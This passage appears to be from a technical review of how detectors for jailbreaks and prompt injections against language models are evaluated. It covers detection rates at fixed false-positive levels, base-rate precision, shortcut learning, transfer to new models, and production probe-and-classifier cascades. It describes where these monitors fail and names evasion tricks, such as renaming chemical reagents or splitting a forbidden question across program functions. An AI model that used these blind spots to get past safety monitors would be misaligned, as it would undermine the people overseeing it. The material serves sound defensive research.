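| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

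At the 1% setting, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. AUROC was also a poor guide to which detector would catch the most. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher average AUROC than the probe (0.962 against 0.938) but caught less than half as many attacks at 1%. On Llama-2, perplexity caught more attacks at 1% than MTK, even though its AUROC was only 0.574, little better than guessing, against MTK's 0.935. Perplexity misses most fluent jailbreaks, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the models because their suffixes are improbable text.

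Small differences in this table mean little. The measured false-positive rates at the 1% setting varied from 0.4% to 2.0%. The probe's 41.6% was measured at 0.4%, so it might have caught more at exactly 1%. The average also gives a family with 19 prompts as much weight as one with 500. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe to every model except Llama-2, and HiddenDetect to all four. They warn against using the results as a ranking. Even so, GradSafe did much better here than in the MTK paper, with an average AUROC of 0.947 on Llama-3, compared with the 0.632 Zhang and colleagues reported over a similar set of attacks.

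Detectors that don't use internal signals can also have low detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several prompt-injection detectors, including an LLM judge and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, on a mixture of benchmarks. At this false-positive rate, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks.

### Changing the reference set

Which attacks a detector misses also depends on the examples it compares new prompts with. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference set at random and changed nothing else, the share of SAA prompts it caught on Mistral varied from 0% to 100%. But the average AUROC barely changed across complete reruns with other random seeds. The seeds that come with MTK's code gave the highest average AUROC of about 50 runs on three of the models and the second highest on Llama-2, so the published results are probably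 near the best the method can do.

To test whether particular examples cause these changes, they replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts. As a control, they instead replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold to give 5% false positives. The table gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average rate for the other eleven families, with each figure averaged over three reference sets.

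| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary malicious prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-style prompts | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-style examples removed the blind spot but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points. On Llama-2, they improved detection of SAA without lowering detection of the other families compared with the control. On Mistral, they lowered detection of both SAA and the other families, the latter to 9.5%. Anyone who updates a detector after each new attack therefore has to test it again on all the old ones.

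MTK's method helps explain why it could miss SAA. The isolation forest flags prompts that are unusual compared with harmless ones, whether or not they are close to malicious ones. On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts had *fewer* malicious prompts among their nearest neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did.

A few faulty examples can affect the ranking. Some of the malicious reference prompts came from a public dataset with three formatting errors. On Llama-2, the AUROC on SAA tended to be higher when a random reference set included more of these errors (rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws). Replacing the faulty prompts with ordinary malicious ones lowered the AUROC.

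### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day, of which 0.1% are attacks, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 41.6% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,000 attacks, it catches 416 and misses 584. Of the 999,000 harmless prompts, it flags 9,990. Only 416 of the 10,406 alarms, or about 4%, are real. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks,

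precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

A detector that caught all 1,000 attacks would still have a precision of only 9%, while reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the original detector's precision to 29%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for a defence that stops 90% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate. Its precision is 47.6% if attacks make up 1% of interactions and 8.3% if they make up 0.1%.

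Test sets rarely show how low a detector's precision falls when attacks are rare, because they contain far too many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

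Whether a precision of 4% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Blocking 9,990 harmless prompts a day would annoy many users, but sending 10,406 prompts to a slower and more accurate check could take fairly little compute. If that check caught 90% of the attacks it received and flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, 374 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, when some harmless prompts are likely to trigger both.

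### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

"What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" is a harmless question, but it contains a word that often appears in harmful ones. OR-Bench, like XSTest, collects prompts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues set several detectors to flag 5% of ordinary prompts and then tested them on OR-Bench. MTK flagged 2% of the OR-Bench prompts, GradSafe 9%, Gradient Cuff 12%, a classifier on the last layer's activations 32%, and SelfDefend, which queries another language model, 55%.

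MTK had an advantage because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench itself. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, false alarms usually fell, but often so did the number of attacks caught. GradSafe's false-positive rate, for example, fell from 9% to 8%, and its true-positive rate from 71% to 67%. This suggests that MTK's better results are partly due to its method, but it doesn't show how MTK would do on alarming-sounding prompts from other sources.

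The benefit may not carry over. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained text classifiers to detect prompt injections. One had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out test data but flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public datasets. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but many remained on the public prompts. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts.

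Some apparent false alarms come from disagreement about what should be flagged. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) put harmless requests into jailbreak templates and counted every flag as an error. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for general language models used as judges. Many of those flags would be correct for an operator who wants to detect jailbreak templates.

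Such prompts can use up a false-alarm budget quickly. If they make up 2% of traffic and a detector flags a third of them, they add about 0.7 percentage points to the false-positive rate. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues' detector had a precision of 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult.

### When the labels are wrong

A true-positive rate for *successful* jailbreaks also depends on how success is judged. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, had labelled harmful. Only three met a stricter standard of containing harm that someone could act on. A detector that flagged 30 of the 40 prompts would seem to catch 75% of successful attacks, but the ten it missed could include all three that met the stricter standard. The team therefore counted attack prompts caught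 rather than harmful responses prevented.

The same classifier looks much better in another comparison. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared it with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. The majority agreed with 83.5% of its harmful labels, and the classifier found 97.4% of the responses that the majority considered harmful. Both results can be right, because the two comparisons used different responses and because a response can comply with a harmful request without giving usable help. Three small general-purpose models did far worse as judges and found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), agreement among three automated judges was only about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

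Errors in the harmless labels also affect the threshold, especially when it is strict. In a calibration set of 1,000 prompts labelled harmless, a 1% limit allows ten to score above the threshold. If five of those ten are mislabelled attacks, only five are harmless, so the threshold is stricter than intended and the detector misses attacks it could have caught within the limit.

### What an evaluation should report

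AUROC is still useful for comparing rankings, but an operator who has to choose a detector also needs to know:

- what the positive label means and, if an automated judge assigned it, how often people agree with that judge on a sample of the same responses;
- where the calibration prompts came from, and the false-positive rate on separate traffic like the operator's own, with ordinary prompts and alarming-sounding ones counted separately;
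- the true-positive rate for each attack family at that same threshold, with the number of prompts in each;
- how much these rates change when the builder redraws the reference set;
- the precision over a range of plausible attack rates, since hardly anyone knows the real one.

Verifying a low false-positive rate takes many harmless prompts. Five false alarms in 500 prompts is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be from 0.3% to 2.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a detector has to process about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

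## Checking that a detector works on new data and new models

If a builder splits one dataset at random into training and test sets, both contain the same attack methods, the same sources of harmless text and signals from the same model. A good test result then shows only that the detector works on data similar to its training data. Once deployed, it will eventually have to handle a new jailbreak, a new kind of document or a new model.

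Three tests simulate these changes. The first leaves each attack family out of training in turn and tests the detector on it. The second does the same with each dataset (or kind of task), and the third with each model. A detector can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other two.

### New attack methods

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, presumably including the 300 unaltered requests, which they ran on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used the HarmBench classifier to label which attempts succeeded, then trained probes to predict success from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had answered.

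Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a random split, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

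Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features, though they acknowledge that shared features might exist in a form their probes can't capture. The probes may also have partly learned to recognize the jailbreak methods. On the Mistral model, one well-known template succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median method succeeded 26% of the time. A probe that only recognized the template would do well on a random split, but recognizing it wouldn't help with a method the probe had never seen. Comparing the probes with a simple table of each method's success rate would show how much of their accuracy comes from recognizing methods.

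The accuracies are only rough estimates for the models that resisted most attacks. The best attack on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on only about 42 of the 300 requests (14%).

A detector that never trains on jailbreaks doesn't avoid the problem, as MTK's failure on SAA prompts shows.

### New datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary messages. The detector was logistic regression on the last layer's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and pooled the scores from all the tests. On three other models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

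Some of this fall may come from the pooling, because each test uses a separately trained classifier and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy within single datasets also fell. On one mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from that set and 69.1% when it hadn't.

The pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular dataset. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections in tool results, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The same procedure on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none of the InjecAgent attacks.

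A partial remedy is to change what the probe reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then removes the instruction so that it can't affect the real answer. With each of nine datasets held out in turn, the average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already close to the maximum.

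Meaningless labels worked almost as well as real ones. Telling Llama to classify the input as "A" or "B" raised the AUROC by 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference. The instruction to classify seems to matter more than the categories, although naming the real categories did help at a 1% false-positive rate. Even the largest gain is less than half of the 8.4 points that Fomin's probe lost on the same Llama model, though the two benchmarks differ.

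### From short prompts to agent tasks

Attention-based detectors have a similar problem going from short prompts to the long tool results that agents read. Attention Tracker, which averages the focus scores of a few selected heads, had an average AUROC of 0.97 on deepset's short prompts and 0.57 on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee plotted its scores on Llama-3-8B, and the scores for harmless and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped.

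Their own detector, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each one a weight. It computes the mean μ and variance σ² of each head's focus score FS for harmless inputs and for attacks, and then sets

w = (μ(attack) − μ(benign)) / ((1 − ε)(σ²(attack) + σ²(benign)) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents a head with almost no variance from getting a very large weight. The detector's score is the sum of w · FS over all heads, and a higher score means an attack is more likely. The score is a *linear discriminant*, a standard way to separate two groups with a weighted sum.

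Suppose that, under attack, one head's focus score falls from 0.70 to 0.35, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. With ε = 0, its weight is −0.35/0.0025 = −140. A second head's focus score rises from 0.50 to 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10 both with and without the attack, so its weight is 0.10/0.02 = 5. Attention Tracker would give the first head full weight and exclude the second.

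This matters on AgentDojo, where 42% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B paid a *larger* share of attention to the instruction when there was an attack. They accounted for 27% of the total squared weight, while such heads accounted for less than 4% on the other datasets. The weights learned on AgentDojo also had little similarity to those learned on the other datasets (cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17), so agent tasks seem to involve different heads.

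The table gives AUROCs averaged over five models. The "Another dataset" values average the results of training separately on each of the three other datasets in the table. The activation classifier is logistic regression on the last layer.

| Detector | Trained on | deepset | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | synthetic sentences | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
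| AttnDA | synthetic sentences | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Attention Tracker | same dataset | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| AttnDA | same dataset | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Activation classifier | same dataset | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Attention Tracker | another dataset | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AttnDA | another dataset | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Activation classifier | another dataset | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

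AttnDA works on AgentDojo only if its training data also come from AgentDojo. AttnDA averages 0.79 across all transfers to another dataset, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for the activation classifier. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that activations contain more detail about particular words, which makes overfitting easier. Fomin's probes did far better on unseen datasets, but they were trained on about 16 other datasets rather than one.

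AttnDA treats the heads as independent, though they aren't. Kawasaki and Lee also tried a version that accounts for correlations between heads, training it on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B. Including the correlations raised AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.88 to 0.92 but lowered the average on the other three datasets from 0.84 to 0.62. The likely reason is that there were far too many correlations to estimate from so little data. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, and therefore 56,280 pairs of heads, while the AgentDojo data had only 51 samples to divide between training and testing. With much more data, the correlations might well be worth including.

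The headline result, AttnDA's AUROC of 0.94, is also uncertain because it comes from those 51 samples, which cover two of AgentDojo's four application areas. Resampling the test data gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00, and that interval leaves out the uncertainty from the small training set. The InjecAgent data had only 16 harmless samples. For LLMail-Inject, Kawasaki and Lee made the harmless emails by having GPT-4o-mini remove the injections from the malicious ones. The harmless emails are therefore usually shorter, and a classifier could use length to tell them apart without detecting anything malicious.

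### New models

A new model is harder for these detectors than a new dataset, because the detector's inputs change meaning. Head 13 in layer 30 of one model has no particular relation to head 13 in layer 30 of another.

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) computed the lookback ratio for the same hallucinated token in every attention head of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Lookback Lens uses this ratio to compare attention on the prompt with attention on the response. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, and across the 1,024 pairs of heads in matching positions, the correlation between the two models' ratios was 0.04.

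More powerful classifiers don't solve this if they depend on the order of the heads. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARM, which combines all the heads in one attention graph. Each link between two tokens carries a list of attention weights, one per head. A *graph neural network* then repeatedly updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens it attends to. Links to the prompt and links to the response have different labels, so the network can add up the two kinds of attention separately and take their ratio. CHARM can therefore reproduce Lookback Lens as a special case.

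Frasca and colleagues report promising transfer to new datasets. But CHARM's network learns what each position in the list of heads represents, and the same positions represent something different in a new model.

LEMON also uses an attention graph, but it doesn't depend on the order of the heads. This order is arbitrary within a layer, because swapping two heads, along with the parameters that process their outputs, doesn't change the model's behavior. Suppose the two heads of a layer have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in one model, and 0.2 and 0.8 in another. A classifier that multiplies the first weight by 3 and subtracts the second gets 2.2 for one model and −0.2 for the other. A classifier that adds the squares of the weights gets 0.68 for both.

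LEMON works like the second calculation, with a learned function in place of squaring. One version applies the same function to every head separately before combining the results. Another also mixes information between heads and layers, using sums that don't depend on the order of the heads. Layers can't be reordered, since each one uses the output of the one before. But because models have different depths, LEMON treats a shift of all the layers as if it made no difference, which is only an approximation.

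Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained each detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The hallucination tests covered summaries, answers to questions and text written from structured data. In the jailbreak test, the detector predicted from the prompt alone whether the attack would succeed. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | Hallucinations | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
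| Token probabilities | 0.598 | not tested |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 | not tested |
| Lookback Lens, after matching heads between models | 0.571 | not tested |
| Average attention to the instructions | not tested | 0.585 |
| Activation probe | 0.514 | 0.472 |
| CHARM | 0.481 | 0.501 |
| LEMON, each head separately | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| LEMON, mixing heads and layers | 0.678 | 0.650 |

Lookback Lens, activation probes and CHARM do about as well as guessing on a new model. LEMON clearly does better, and part of its advantage on hallucinations comes from using the probabilities of the generated tokens as well as attention. A version with only the probabilities scored 0.645, so the attention graph added about five points. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, supplied the labels for models that the benchmark's annotations didn't cover.

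LEMON also did better than token probabilities when both the models and the datasets were new, with an average AUROC of about 0.68 compared with 0.54. This test covered ten models, with 53 to 100 responses from each.

The jailbreak result is narrower because Bar-Shalom and colleagues appended the same GCG suffix to every harmful request. The score of 0.650 therefore measures how well LEMON predicts the success of a single attack on a new model, not whether it would detect other attack families. Scores ranged from 0.550 on Mistral-Nemo to 0.751 on Llama-2-7B.

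These scores are far too low for raising alarms automatically. If the detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width for both groups, an AUROC of 0.694 would mean catching about 18% of hallucinations at a 5% false-positive rate and about 5% at a 1% rate. An AUROC of 0.650 for jailbreaks would mean catching about 14% and 4%. LEMON might still help decide which responses to check first when no one has yet labeled a new model's mistakes. Adapting it with a few labeled examples from the new model improved the results further.

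### What the detector may have learned instead

Testing a detector on held-out data can show that it fails, but not what it learned. It may have learned a *shortcut*, a property that separates attacks from harmless inputs in the training data but has nothing to do with malice. If the held-out data has the same shortcut, the detector will still pass the test.

#### Which dataset a prompt comes from

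Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active units.

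To find which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared their weights in the full classifier with their weights when a dataset was missing. If feature j has weight wⱼ normally and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ without dataset i, its *retention* is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

For example, if a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without one dataset and 0.3 without another, its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces the share of shortcuts from 28% to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%.

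Fomin doesn't attribute the poor results on new datasets to these shortcuts. Removing all 14 features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features contained much the same information. The gap between random splits and unseen datasets was also large on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

Seven standard remedies, such as giving some prompts more weight in training, barely reduced the gap. Removing the directions in the activations that identify the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems useful for recognizing attacks.

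*False Sense of Security* (2025) raised the same concern about probes that score almost perfectly on data like their training data. According to David and Fomin's summary, these probes had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction. Results with the labels "A" and "B" show that David and Fomin's own improvement didn't depend on naming malice, but they don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

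#### Whether there is a banner at all

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B as an agent that reads screenshots of web pages. They placed malicious banners on some of the screenshots and trained an activation probe to find them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. They then changed the text of each banner, keeping its position, shape, font and color the same, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

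| Content of the banner | AUROC against screenshots without a banner | AUROC of malicious banners against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe flagged scrambled text as readily as an attack, so most of its high score came from the presence of a banner with text. But it tended to rank malicious instructions above harmless ones, so it may have learned something about their content. The test had only 20 cases of each kind and five different harmless instructions. The scrambled text also kept the attack's punctuation and capital letters, which might have affected the result.

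The probe's AUROC was only 0.705 for injections in the page's text and 0.771 for those in tool results. Logistic regression on four numbers describing position and length scored 1.000. But this baseline was almost certain to score well, because one of the numbers was the difference in length from the same input without the injection, which is always zero for a clean input. The result shows that a classifier could pass this test without reading the text. It doesn't show that length would be a good detector in practice, because an operator never has the clean version to compare with.

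Li and colleagues also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels, and it scored 0.492 on the real labels. This is a useful check that the evaluation doesn't give high scores to a probe trained on meaningless labels. It can't reveal whether a probe trained on the real labels relies on shortcuts such as the length or position of the text, because shuffling also destroys any relation between those features and the labels.

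#### Where the agent is in its task

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used a fairer baseline and found much the same problem in six open models on AgentDojo. The usual procedure takes the moments just after an agent has read an injection as positive examples and all other moments in the same runs as negative examples. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make tool results longer. Logistic regression on four measures of position in the conversation and three of length had an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 without using the model, compared with 0.97–1.00 for the activation probes.

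They exposed the shortcuts by testing several versions of each moment. The *clean twin* is the same point in a run of the same task without an injection. The *look-alike* puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Another version contains a harmless instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The last contains the attacker's request without the attack's formatting.

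Kale and Vishwanath then added clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data. The table shows the share of each version that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, as the median over the six models. "New applications" means that the probes were trained on two of AgentDojo's applications and tested on the other two.

| Version | Should be flagged? | Usual training, familiar applications | Added examples, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Added examples, new applications |
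|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | no | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | no | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | no | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The added examples removed most of the false alarms, including many on harmless instructions, which were never in the training data. Both twins and look-alikes were necessary. In familiar applications, adding only twins left 89% of look-alikes flagged, and adding only look-alikes left 37% of twins flagged. The improvement also depended partly on formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the retrained probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications.

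In new applications, reducing false alarms meant missing many plain-text attacks. Some of the good results in familiar applications may also come from probes detecting a repeated name or number, because AgentDojo uses the same attacker account throughout each application.

The threshold determines how much the shortcuts matter. Kale and Vishwanath also set it so that only 1% of the new application's normal tool results raised an alarm. At that threshold, even the probe with the usual training raised no alarm on most clean twins. It caught 87% of successful attacks, compared with 74% for the probe trained with added examples. An operator who can set the threshold using local traffic may therefore catch fewer attacks by training against the shortcuts.

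## Choosing between attribution signals, activation probes and output filters

In 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all described activation probes that they run, or have tested, on live traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI run a second, slower check on what the probe flags, and Google DeepMind found that such a combination worked best. None of the three describes using attribution scores this way, but they published no comparison with attribution, so their use of probes doesn't show that attribution works less well. Still, anyone proposing an attribution-based detector has to explain what it does better than a probe with a second check.

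### Output filters

An output filter needs only text. To build one, developers write a policy, collect or generate labeled examples, and fine-tune a language model to estimate the probability that a text breaks the policy.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filters. They were trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that allows, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not with making restricted chemicals. One classifier checked the prompt, and another checked the response as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage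 points.

A filter that reads only the response can miss harm that depends on the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Other attackers split a forbidden question across several functions in a program and told the model to reassemble it. The team therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of the response together with the conversation that led to it. It used about 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers.

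### Training a probe to follow a conversation

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations ψₜ at each token t and converts it to a probability:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b,  p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to compute a weighted sum of them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

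Each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge every token as it appears. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout this shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet.

Two changes to the training deal with this. First, the probe averages zₜ over the last 16 tokens, so one odd word can't raise an alarm. Second, training gives each position a weight that depends on its averaged score z̄ₜ:

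weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

The sum runs over all positions, and τ is 1. Suppose a conversation has three positions with scores of −4, 0 and 3. Their weights are 0.001, 0.047 and 0.952. If the conversation is harmful, training concentrates on the third position, which already has a high score, and has almost no effect on the harmless opening. If the conversation is harmless, the third position's high score is a false positive, and training lowers it.

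They tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks when it used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and did worse with fewer layers. It did almost as well as a filter fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and better than a filter a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the filters did.

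### Anthropic's cascade

The final system runs the probe on everything. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, an exchange classifier built on Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −3.0, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below the final threshold of 0, so the response continues. If the classifier gives −1.0 instead, the combined score is 0.65 and the system blocks the response.

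The table compares four systems. A "serious jailbreak" gets a model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
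| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation. Replacing it with a probe eliminated almost all of that.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, attackers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts and about four in 198,000. They found two and one, respectively, which could be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

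Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the 2025 system to 0.05%. Compared with the first system in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

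The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage during a one-month trial that began in December 2025. Per million queries, that means about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Most of the probe's alarms therefore required some extra compute but didn't lead to a refusal.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security questions, such as a student asking how attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. The probes use only the input's activations at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

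The probes' main problem was long prompts. The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 5 instead. But a longer harmless prompt is more likely to contain ten consecutive tokens that score high by chance.

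The selected probe weights the tokens within each ten-token window by learned importance, then takes the highest-scoring window. It was trained only on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources in the experiments. The "attention probe" in the table applies similar learned weights across the entire prompt. These weights are the probe's own, not the model's attention weights. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

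| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
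| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe looks acceptable on short attacks but misses nearly all attacks in long prompts. Relying too heavily on single tokens is just as bad. One variant that used only the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

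The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash and is roughly as accurate on short attacks. It does noticeably worse when the harm emerges over several turns or inside a story. It would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary short prompts, which is too many to refuse outright.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Their error measure weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might prefer a different probe.

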